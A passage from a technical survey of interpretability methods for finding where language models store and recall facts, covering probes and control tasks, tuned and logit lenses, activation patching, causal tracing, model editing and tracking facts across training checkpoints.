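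A control of this kind works only if the same subjects occur in training and testing. If the test countries are held out of training, no probe can predict their random labels, so accuracy on the control falls to chance and selectivity adds no information beyond ordinary accuracy. Holding out countries prevents the probe from memorising pairs, but the probe can still learn rules from the labels, such as that countries ending in "-stan" are in Asia.

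Other researchers have disputed what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that predicting random labels is a rather trivial task, unlike language, because the best model for it simply memorises them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones, although other tests had suggested that this probe was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't already contain what a probe needs to predict random labels. If the probe alone were responsible for learning them, it should do equally well on any representation.

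Some probes, such as difference-in-means probes, have almost no capacity to memorise. A difference-in-means probe's direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tests such probes on held-out examples and compares them with random labels and random directions. The two controls differed more in the spread of their scores than in their averages, so a probe could look better than chance against one and unremarkable against the other.

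### Measuring how hard a fact is to extract

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of how much data, or how large a probe, it takes to reach that accuracy. Imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. For the first block there is no probe, so each label costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use the probes' predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The total, called the online code length, is

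L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ( labels in block i+1, given their activations ),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

For example, 16 statements, each true or false, can be split into blocks of four, four and eight. The labels in the first block always take 4 bits to encode. At layer 20, a probe trained on four statements gives the right label a probability of 0.9 for each of the next four, and a probe trained on eight gives 0.95 for each of the last eight. These two blocks take about 0.6 bits each, for a total of 5.2 bits. At layer 10, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.7, and the total is 12.1 bits. With a few thousand training examples, probes at both layers might reach 95% accuracy. The layers would then look equal by accuracy, but the code lengths show that truth is much easier to extract at layer 20.

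On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones. Encoding the real tags with the probe took 96 kilobits and encoding the random tags took 515, compared with about 5,100 for either set without a probe. At ELMo's input layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer (302 kilobits against 173). Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's parameters, and got similar results.

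The measure should work well for many facts. If the activations identify only the country, the probe has to learn most continents one by one, and each one adds bits to the total. If the activations contain the continent in a consistent form, the probe can learn one rule from a few countries and apply it to the rest.

However, the code for real tags was shorter at ELMo's first layer than at its second (96 kilobits against 115), while selectivity was higher at the second. So careful researchers using different measures could still disagree about which layer best represents a property. Neither study examined stored facts, and it isn't clear which measure would better identify their onset layer.

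### Labels from outside or from the model

A tuned lens can't learn facts from a researcher's labels, because Belrose and colleagues trained it only to match the model's own output. But it can miss information that doesn't affect the model's next token, including a correct answer that later layers discard. The lens can also compute the model's answer itself from the subject, and the usual forms of control tasks and code lengths would not detect this.

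Matching the output may be a particularly poor training target at positions where the next token has little to do with the content. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the image positions of four vision-language models. The tuned lens improved on the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one model and did worse in the other three.

### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to test whether models contain more facts than they express. They paired correct answers with plausible wrong ones and defined a knowledge score, K, as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. They call a method external if it uses only the model's output probabilities and internal if it uses the activations. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than *every* external method, by a statistically significant margin.

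They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on questions about who people married, which companies made products, which labels musicians recorded for and who wrote particular books. They left out questions about capitals because there are only about 200, which makes guessing too easy. For each question, they collected the model's default answer and 1,000 random samples, and had another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, mark each answer right or wrong. For the 64% of questions where the model had not given the reference answer, they added it by hand.

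The internal method was a linear probe that read the activation after the model had processed the question and one candidate answer. It was trained on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly by default, each paired with that correct answer and a wrong one sampled from the same model. If the training set had included questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows the answer instead of which answer is right.

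The question of which company produces the Volvo B58 shows how far the scoring methods can differ. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidate answers were Gemma's samples plus the reference answer. Two were correct and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

| Scoring method | Highest-scoring answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
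| Probability of generating the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked | Volvo Buses and BMW Group (tied) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe gave a higher K than any external method. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge probably depends a lot on the model.

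Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score also raised the models' accuracy on the questions from 21.2% by default to 23.7%. When the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates, the probe chose correctly for 32.0% of the questions, which means many of the correct answers it could identify had never appeared in the samples.

### Recall or recognition

The probe's best results are closer to recognition than to recall, because Gekhman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to process before they read the activation. Their strictest claim concerns the 7.2% of questions for which no correct answer appeared in 1,000 samples and the reference answer had a probability below 1%, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate. This does not show that the activations encoded the correct answer before the researchers put it in the prompt.

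The model has more information when it is shown the answer. It may have learned from a text about Volvo Buses that the company makes the B58, yet fail to name the company when asked who makes the B58. The results for the external methods, which do not use activations, also suggest a gap between recognising and recalling. Asking the model whether an answer was correct worked better in every setting than using the probability of generating it.

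Chance probably explains little of the result. The counts in Gekhman and colleagues' check of their marking imply that the models gave more than 200 different answers to the average question about a spouse, so a random score would rarely put the one correct answer first. The probe also can't simply have tracked how likely the model was to produce each answer, because the correct answers in these cases were among the least likely.

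The probe might have learned a subtler shortcut, which is to prefer names in their standard form. The correct answers in its training set all matched the reference answer from Wikidata, a public database, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which often produces odd text. The reference answers that the researchers added by hand also have the standard form, so this shortcut would favor them. Researchers could test this by adding the reference answer from a different question, such as the name of another person's spouse, and measuring how often the probe ranks it first.

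The probe can also rank an answer highly and still classify it as incorrect. For the Volvo question, it gave probabilities of 0.465 to "Volvo Buses", 0.080 to "Volvo", and less to the others. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would have classified all six answers as incorrect, including the two correct ones.

This affects attempts to identify the layer where the knowledge first appears, though it doesn't mean the knowledge isn't real. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe for every layer and kept the one that did best on separate questions. This shows where correctness was easiest to read, which may be later than where it first appeared. Their probe also reads a position after the answer, while a lens at the end of the question reads a position before it. If the probe succeeds at layer 15 after "Paris", the model may recognise "Paris" as the right answer by that layer, but it may not have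 recalled "Paris" by layer 15 at the previous word.

### Truth probes on the model's own answers

Servedio and colleagues tested whether truth probes still work on statements a model writes itself. They first reproduced a study by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who trained small neural networks with three hidden layers to classify statements as true or false from the last token's activation. The statements followed fixed templates and covered six topics, from cities to chemical elements. Each probe was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth.

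The reproduction succeeded, with probes on Llama-2-7B averaging about 83% accuracy at layer 16 of 32. In the next experiment, Servedio and colleagues replaced the false statements with more plausible ones, to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true statements. Accuracy at the same layer fell to about 74%, or 77% for probes trained on the new statements.

Finally, they had the models answer quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times each. They kept the questions that a model got right about half the time, so that correct and incorrect answers to the same question were roughly balanced. They held out quiz websites in turn and trained the probes on other TriviaQA answers. The best average accuracy on the held-out websites was about 59% for Llama-2-7B and 58% for OPT-6.7B, compared with about 50% for guessing. Since the probes were trained on TriviaQA answers,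 a mismatch between templates and natural text doesn't explain the weak results.

The choice of questions accounts for part of the fall. A model that answers correctly half the time may have no settled knowledge of the fact, which would leave little for a probe to find. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also had an easier task in one respect, because it only had to rank answers to the same question, while Servedio and colleagues' probes had to judge answers to different questions by one standard. A probe that gives every answer to a hard question a low score can still rank them correctly, as in the Volvo example. The two results are compatible, but they make it hard to claim that a model has a single, general signal for truth that any probe could find.

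The choice of statements also changed which layer seemed to represent truth most clearly. On the template statements, probes for OPT-6.7B did best at layer 20 (71%), in the middle of the network, and worse at layer 28 (66%), near the end. On a small set of sentences that OPT had written itself, accuracy rose from 56% at layer 16 to 64% at layer 28.

### How much information a lens keeps

If a fact is in the activations but not in a lens's top tokens, the lens may have lost it, or its scores for lower-ranked tokens may still contain it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained linear probes to recover other details of the picture from the residual stream, from the tuned lens's scores for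 "yes" and "no" at every layer, and from the model's final scores. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| What the probe reads | Object's colour | Object's material | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 85% | 84% | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens, "yes" and "no" at every layer | 62% | 69% | 1.13 |
| Final scores of an equal number of values | 85% | 71% | 1.27 |
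| Final scores of "yes" and "no" only | 14% | 50% | 1.78 |
| Guessing | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |

The questions often name the object's colour, so its material and the number of other objects are better tests of information that the answer doesn't require. The residual stream contained the most information of this kind. The tuned lens kept much of it, even though the probe used only two tokens per layer. The final scores also kept much of it when the probe used more than the scores for "yes" and "no".

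A lens loses information mainly when someone looks at only a few of its scores. It produces tens of thousands of them, many more than the number of values in the input vector, and in principle a researcher could usually reconstruct most of that vector from the full set. A lens and a probe therefore differ in which patterns count as the answer. If "Paris" ranks 400th at layer 12, a probe might still identify the capital from a reliable pattern across the other scores.

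Fedzechkina and colleagues also compared layers. Probes on the residual stream did best at an intermediate layer, whereas probes on the lens's scores did best at the last one. That fits the view that information is available before it takes a form that affects the output. But these details were all in the image the model was given, so the experiment doesn't show that *stored* facts follow the same pattern.

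### When a probe gives an earlier layer than a lens

A probe should give an earlier onset layer than a lens when the answer is present in a form that doesn't yet raise its token's score. With the logit lens, this can happen just because the layer uses a different basis. A tuned lens corrects for that, so any remaining gap needs another explanation. The model may not be about to output the answer, as with the letter counts that Datta and colleagues decoded from models that answered wrongly. Or the answer may be available only through a pattern that the tuned lens didn't learn to use in training because it has too little effect on the model's output on ordinary text.

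A probe can also detect a fact too early because it infers the fact itself from other information in the representation. If layer 8 encodes "France" and the probe has learned to map countries to continents, it will output "Europe" at layer 8 even if the model only makes that connection at layer 15. A tuned lens can make the same error, but a probe for a single relation is more prone to it because it is trained on that relation, while the lens has to learn the connection from the model's outputs on general text.

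| Method | Gives too early a layer when… | Gives too late a layer, or none, when… |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | it learns the fact, or a rule for finding it, from the labels | it has too few examples, or the fact isn't encoded in a way the probe can read |
| Tuned lens | it predicts the answer from the subject or the type of question | the fact has little effect on the next token |
| Logit lens | it favours the answer's token on every prompt | the layer uses a different basis from the output |

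The probe's errors are the easiest to reduce because the researcher controls its training. Held-out subjects, random labels and smaller probes all help, and with invented biographies the researcher can also control which facts the model was trained on. If a probe still detects a fact from layer 12 and a tuned lens detects it only from layer 20, the model may represent the fact at layer 12 and be preparing to output it by layer 20. It is equally possible that layer 12 contains only related information from which the probe computes the fact. More accurate probes can't distinguish between these possibilities, but amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and then checks the model's answer, can at least test whether the model depends on that information.

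## Interventions that test whether decoded information is used

Amnesic probing removes information from an activation. In activation patching, a researcher instead copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether this changes the answer.

### Patching France into Italy

Activation patching needs two prompts with the same number of tokens, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides the method into three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the France prompt and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Italy prompt. In the patched run, the model processes the Italy prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation, such as the vector at "is" after layer 20, with the saved one from the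 France prompt. The later layers then run as usual. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", replacing that one vector was enough to change it.

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the effect with the logit difference (LD), which here is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The recovered effect is

R = (LD in the patched run − LD in the corrupted run) / (LD in the clean run − LD in the corrupted run).

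The patching score is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions, still uses this score.

Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 5 in the clean run and trails it by 5 in the corrupted run. If "Paris" leads by 2 after the patch at layer 20, the recovered effect is (2 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.7. Repeating the patch at other layers and positions of an invented 32-layer model might give these values:

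| Vector copied after layer… | 0 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the country's name | 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| At "is" | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 |

The design fixes the values at both ends. The two prompts differ only in the country's name, so copying its embedding recreates the France run exactly. After the last layer, only the vector at "is" affects the answer. The values in between show where the model holds the information that distinguishes France from Italy. Here, that information moves to "is" mostly between layers 8 and 24.

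With a threshold of 0.5, the onset layer at "is" would lie between 17 and 20. But the vector at layer 20 might contain only "France" and "capital", and the remaining layers might still have to produce "Paris" from them. The patch would succeed either way, so it shows that the model uses some information in the vector, but not that this information is the answer.

### Sufficient or necessary

Copying an activation from the France run into the Italy run tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce "Paris". Replacing an activation in the France run with the one from the Italy run tests whether the original was necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the first test denoising and the second noising.

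Restoring an activation and corrupting it can give opposite results, because restoring tests whether the activation is sufficient for the answer and corrupting tests whether it is necessary. Suppose that in a prompt about the capital of France, two attention heads each bring "Paris" to the last token, and either one is enough to produce the answer. Copying one head's output into a run on the same prompt about Italy produces "Paris", but corrupting that head in the France run doesn't change the answer, because the other head still works.

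Now suppose one head supplies the country and the other supplies the relation, and the corrupted prompt is "The language of Italy is". The model needs both heads to produce "Paris", so restoring only one in the corrupted run is not enough, and corrupting either one in the clean run removes the answer. A researcher who ran only one kind of test could therefore dismiss a component that the model relies on.

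Whether a vector appears sufficient also depends on what the two prompts share. If both prompts ask for a capital, the Italy run already supplies the relation, so a vector that carries only the country can appear sufficient for the whole fact.

### Where earlier studies placed recall

The best-known use of patching on facts is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added random noise to the subject's embeddings instead of replacing the subject, then restored one clean activation at a time. On 1,000 statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points.

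Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

A further experiment came closer to testing whether a layer already holds the fact. Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector at the subject's last token but froze the later MLPs at that position, so that they behaved as if the subject were still noisy. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. The middle MLPs evidently still had to process what the lowest layers supplied, and the processing at the subject's position was largely complete after those MLPs. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall the subject's properties at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

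Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined the copying step using attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. To stop the position at "is" from attending to the position at "France", they set the attention score between the two to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. They did this across windows of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in the 28-layer GPT-J, because information blocked at a single layer could already have passed at the layer before.

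Blocking the last token's attention to the subject reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words reduced the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues then used the logit lens to decode the representation at the subject's last token. At upper layers, close to half of the top 50 decoded tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at this position cut that share at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

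The answer itself usually wasn't prominent at the subject's position. For 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer's update to the last token had the model's answer as its top token. At the same layer, the answer's average rank at the subject's position was about 1,000, though a few answers ranked much further down could account for much of that average. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the parameters of a single attention head linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer, so attention seems to hold some factual associations too.

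Geva and colleagues therefore describe recall as three steps: early MLPs add information about the subject to its last token, information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt, and attention in upper layers extracts the answer. On this account, a fact has no single layer of recall. A lens at "is" would find the layer where "Paris" is extracted, whereas causal tracing finds the earlier layers where "France" is processed. An onset at layer 30 on the last token would therefore not contradict a causal tracing peak at layer 15 on the subject.

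The prompts are a weakness. Geva and colleagues used 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL. Saynova and colleagues later examined what is apparently the same set and judged that 510 of the answers probably came from shortcuts.

The peak in the middle layers is also less robust than it first seemed. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time. With noise, they found a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead swapped the subject for a similar one, as in the France and Italy example, the peak almost disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing, but they do not call the noise results illusory. For some arithmetic tasks, swapping subjects gave the sharper peak.

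Newer models may also use different components. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall at the subject's last token. This result is compatible with the claim that processing at the subject comes before extraction at the end of the prompt, but MLPs do not do most of that processing in every model.

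### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues supported their account by editing the model. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one MLP matrix as a table that maps a vector for the subject to a vector for its properties. It changes one entry so that, for example, the model outputs that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits almost always worked, including on most paraphrases, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored where causal tracing had located them.

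Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this inference on individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each at nine layers. If edits work by overwriting a fact where the model stores it, they should work best at layers with a large tracing effect.

Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

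These percentages exaggerate how badly tracing did, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the correct answer from the same noisy input that causal tracing uses.

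An edit at layer 6 can apparently override information that the model would otherwise add at layer 16, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model recalls a fact. It doesn't show that tracing is wrong either, because tracing identifies which activations carry the information during a forward pass, while editing tests which parameters can change the answer.

ROME and a related method, MEMIT, edit layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, but in the same experiment the tracing effect for many facts was strongest at layers 1–3 or 16–20. A peak averaged over 1,000 facts therefore does not identify the layer where the effect is strongest for a single fact, such as the capital of France.

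### Erasing what a probe or lens reads

An intervention can also test whether the model uses the information that a probe or lens has decoded. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and found that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much the property mattered for predicting words. A probe could therefore identify a country's continent with 95% accuracy from information that the model barely uses.

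Belrose and colleagues extended the idea to the tuned lens. A lens does not come with a single property to remove, so they searched for the directions in the activation that most affect its readings. To erase a direction v of length 1, they replaced the activation's coordinate along v with its average over ordinary text, m:

erase(h, v) = h + (m − v · h) · v.

The influence of v on the lens is the average change in its reading, measured by KL divergence:

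influence(v) = average of KL( lens(h) ‖ lens(erase(h, v)) ).

Causal basis extraction finds the direction with the greatest influence, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then erased each direction from the model's activations, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the model's output changed.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. If the lens relied on a pattern that the model ignored, some direction would affect the lens strongly and the model only weakly, but none did. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and every direction had at least a small effect on the model's output.

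Two outputs can change by the same amount in different ways. Erasing a direction might make the lens move from "Paris" to "Rome" while the model moves from "Paris" to "the". Stimulus-response alignment tests for this. For each token, let Δlens be the change in its log probability under the lens, and Δmodel the change in the model's output. After subtracting the weighted average from each set of changes,

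alignment = Σ w · Δlens · Δmodel / √( Σ w · Δlens² × Σ w · Δmodel² ),

where the sums run over the vocabulary and w is the probability that the model originally gave each token. The alignment is 1 if the changes are proportional and −1 if they are proportional but opposite. If the lens lowers "Paris" by 2 and raises "Rome" by 2, and the model lowers and raises them by 1, the alignment is 1 when the two tokens have equal weight.

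In this test, Belrose and colleagues replaced the ten most influential directions together, using values from another text instead of an average. On Pythia 160M, alignment rose towards the later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

### Shared features are not a finished answer

These results are good evidence that the tuned lens and the model depend on many of the same features, but they do not show that the model has already computed what the lens displays.

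Suppose that the vector at "is" after layer 5 identifies the country along one direction but contains nothing specific to its capital. The tuned lens has learned to turn "France" into "Paris", which the model itself does only at layer 20. Replacing the direction for France with the one for Italy changes both the lens's output and the model's final answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The direction has a strong influence on both, and the alignment is close to 1. The results would look the same if layer 5 had already contained "Paris".

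A high correlation is expected in both cases, because the lens is trained to use whatever predicts the model's output. Belrose and colleagues also measured the correlation in two small models on ordinary text, so it could be lower for factual prompts.

Evidence about the order of the steps is more useful for dating a fact. In the Jacobian lens swaps, replacing an intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than replacing the answer. The causal tracing experiment took another approach, which was to freeze MLPs. If a patch at layer 5 stops working once the later MLPs are frozen, the patch still depended on their computation. If it keeps working, the later attention layers might still have produced the answer, since their parameters also encode some facts.

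### Activations the model would not produce

An intervention can give the expected answer for the wrong reason if it puts the model in a state that never occurs on real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can produce such a state. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, although both values are normal on their own. They also found that three common intervention methods produce unnatural activations in practice.

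Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others are not, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains for patches that change only one direction. In an invented example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for France and −1 for Italy, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every real prompt, but would produce "Paris" if it were positive. If a researcher copies France's value along the diagonal between the two axes into the Italy run, the activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers "Paris". The patch works even though the model uses neither coordinate to answer real prompts.

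Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this risk by planting such hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. On every test prompt, the pathways were inactive unless the researchers intervened, so the researchers could switch them off to see which successes depended on them. Three of the four kinds of pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen trained a search method to find the direction that best swapped the pronouns "he" and "she", 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on these three kinds. Measuring how far the patched activations were from natural ones did not expose these wrong successes, because their activations were often closer to natural ones than those of genuine successes.

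The results were more reassuring in unmodified models. When Liu and Chen copied whole vectors, none of the successful patches relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range, and at most 0.8% did with the other standard methods. However, the same check caught at most 2.6% of false successes when a planted pathway used unusual combinations of normal values. The tasks also tested pronouns and grammar, not factual recall. For facts, these results are a reason to copy whole vectors rather than search for a direction that gives the desired answer. Causal basis extraction is less prone to this problem because it selects directions by their effect on the lens, not on the model.

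Several remedies try to keep the model closer to its normal state. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares the values that researchers use to replace an activation:

| Ablation | Replacement | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zero | the model may never produce it |
| Mean | average over many texts | an average of many countries may represent none of them |
| Resampling | value from another, randomly chosen text | may not fit the rest of the activation |
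| Optimal | constant trained to do the least damage | needs training for every component |

Resampling supplies a value that the model actually produced, but if it replaces only part of a vector, the result can still be unnatural, as in the circle example. Optimal ablation replaces a component's value with a trained constant, so that damage caused by a strange replacement value isn't attributed to the component. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, training one constant takes up to 1,000 steps.

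Liu and Chen modified methods that search for a direction so that they penalize unusual activity in later layers. On GPT-2, this cut the share of pronoun successes that depended mainly on a planted pathway from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the search had to avoid the directions the model actually uses, the penalty made false successes less common but did not eliminate them. With the three kinds of pathway that push neurons outside their normal range, the success rate fell from 34.5–66% to 17–41%, but at least 92% of the remaining successes depended mainly on a planted pathway.

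### Later layers that compensate

The effect of removing a component can understate how much the model normally relies on it, because other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after one attention layer was removed during factual recall, a later one often contributed more to the answer. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might have taught them to cope with missing parts.

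*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes two causes of self-repair. One is normalisation. Removing a contribution usually makes the vector smaller, so dividing by its size scales up everything that remains. The other is a later component that normally counteracts an earlier one. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the score of "Paris", which causes a later MLP to subtract 1.4. Removing the head also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.6 rather than 2.

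A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a component. Tests of sufficiency, which restore a component instead of removing it, can also understate its effect. Restoring the head in the example raises the score by only 0.6, because the MLP again subtracts most of what the head adds.

Resampling does not solve this, because both studies used activations from other prompts as replacements and still observed compensation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is a fixed property of the model that an ablation reveals, rather than a special response to damage. On this view, zero, mean and resampling ablation differ mainly in how large a change they make. If so, weakening a component gradually and measuring the output at each strength would show more than deleting it once. The paper also suggests that researchers have found compensation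 only in late layers because their usual measure becomes less reliable further from the output, so early layers may compensate too.

### Choosing the comparison, and paying for it

Even a patch that avoids these problems tests only the difference between two prompts. France and Italy are both in Europe, so copying a vector between their prompts cannot reveal whether the model uses the continent. Replacing Italy with Japan would also test the continent, while replacing "capital" with "language" would test the relation instead of the country. If the recovered effect at "is" reaches 0.5 at layer 12 with one comparison and layer 20 with another, the two results may concern different information. Reporting results separately for several corrupted prompts makes these differences visible.

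The main practical obstacle is the number of runs. A lens can read every layer and position of a prompt from one forward pass, but patching needs a separate run for each combination of layer and position. For the five-token France prompt and the 36 layers of Pythia 12B, that is 180 patched runs, and repeating them at all 143 checkpoints would take 25,740 for one fact and one comparison. Patching only at "France" and "is" would reduce the total to 10,296, and a lens could reduce it further by showing which layers are worth testing. Causal basis extraction also takes a lot of compute, because it has to find the directions at each layer one after another.

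## Following facts across training checkpoints

Testing a model's outputs takes far less compute than patching its activations, so most studies of training time query each checkpoint without examining its intermediate layers. Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on multiple-choice tasks at each of its 143 checkpoints and used its top answers to find the iteration learned, the training step at which it learned each example. They measured prediction depth, which is a layer, by applying a tuned lens to the final checkpoint only. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two measures across the examples of each task.

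### Late layers and late training steps

The idea came from Baldock and colleagues, who had found in image classifiers that predictions for examples the network learns late also tend to settle at late layers. Belrose and colleagues found a positive correlation between when an example is learned and the layer where its prediction settles on all 11 tasks for which they give results. It ranged from 0.156 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, to 0.660 on PiQA, a test of physical common sense. Prediction depths from the logit lens gave a lower correlation on 8 of the 11 tasks, including two where it was negative.

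SciQ, a set of science questions, comes closest to factual recall. Its rank correlation was 0.530, which is still too weak to predict much about any single fact. If the two measures were jointly normal, then in about 68% of pairs of SciQ questions, the one resolved at a deeper layer would also be learned later in training, compared with 50% by chance. A rank correlation also has no units, so it cannot be used to convert "layer 20" into even an approximate training step.

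The correlation between prediction depth and iteration learned does not depend on the model having learned anything true. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions with four options each, the finished model was right only 21.4% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, yet the correlation was 0.498. One possible cause is that the model defaults to the same option in early layers and at early checkpoints. Every example on which it keeps that option would then get both a low prediction depth and an early iteration learned.

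The lens readings also come only from the finished model, so they don't show at which layer the answer settled at step 50,000, or whether it settled at a different layer later in training.

### Facts learned and forgotten on Wikipedia

Using a model's outputs to date when it learned a fact is more informative if the researcher knows when the fact appeared in the training data. In *LMEnt* (2025), Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues trained 12 models of up to one billion parameters on English Wikipedia and labelled the people, places and other entities that each passage mentions. The labels include indirect mentions, so "the team" is labelled as the Buffalo Bills where the article makes that clear. For a pair such as France and Paris, the researchers can list every training step whose text mentions both.

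One study tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps (about 650 million tokens) on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. A fact counted as learned if the model correctly answered at least one question linking the subject to the answer. For each interval, the study selected the facts whose subject and answer appeared together in that interval's training text, then measured what share the model had newly learned and what share it had forgotten.

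The model both learned and forgot a larger share of the facts that appeared more often. Over all intervals, it forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. It learned the largest share in the final 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. Learning peaked between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for questions about countries and between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for questions about religion.

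A passage that mentions France and Paris may not say that Paris is the capital, so counting passages that mention both entities overstates how often the fact appeared in the training data. These counts still correlated with accuracy more strongly than Wikipedia page views, the usual substitute, did. Wording also seemed to matter. Among facts with more than 1,000 such passages, those the model got right had a larger share of passages that named both entities instead of using a pronoun or a description.

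Some of the forgetting could be noise from facts that the model only barely gets right or wrong. Gottesman and colleagues counted how often the answers to such facts flipped between right and wrong over six checkpoints, 100,000 steps apart. They then put a false statement before the question, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and checked whether the finished model repeated it. The more often an answer had flipped during training, the more likely the model was to repeat the false one. Flips therefore seem to mark facts that the model has learned only weakly. For such a fact, the first correct checkpoint is a poor estimate of when the model learned it, because the model may soon lose the answer again.

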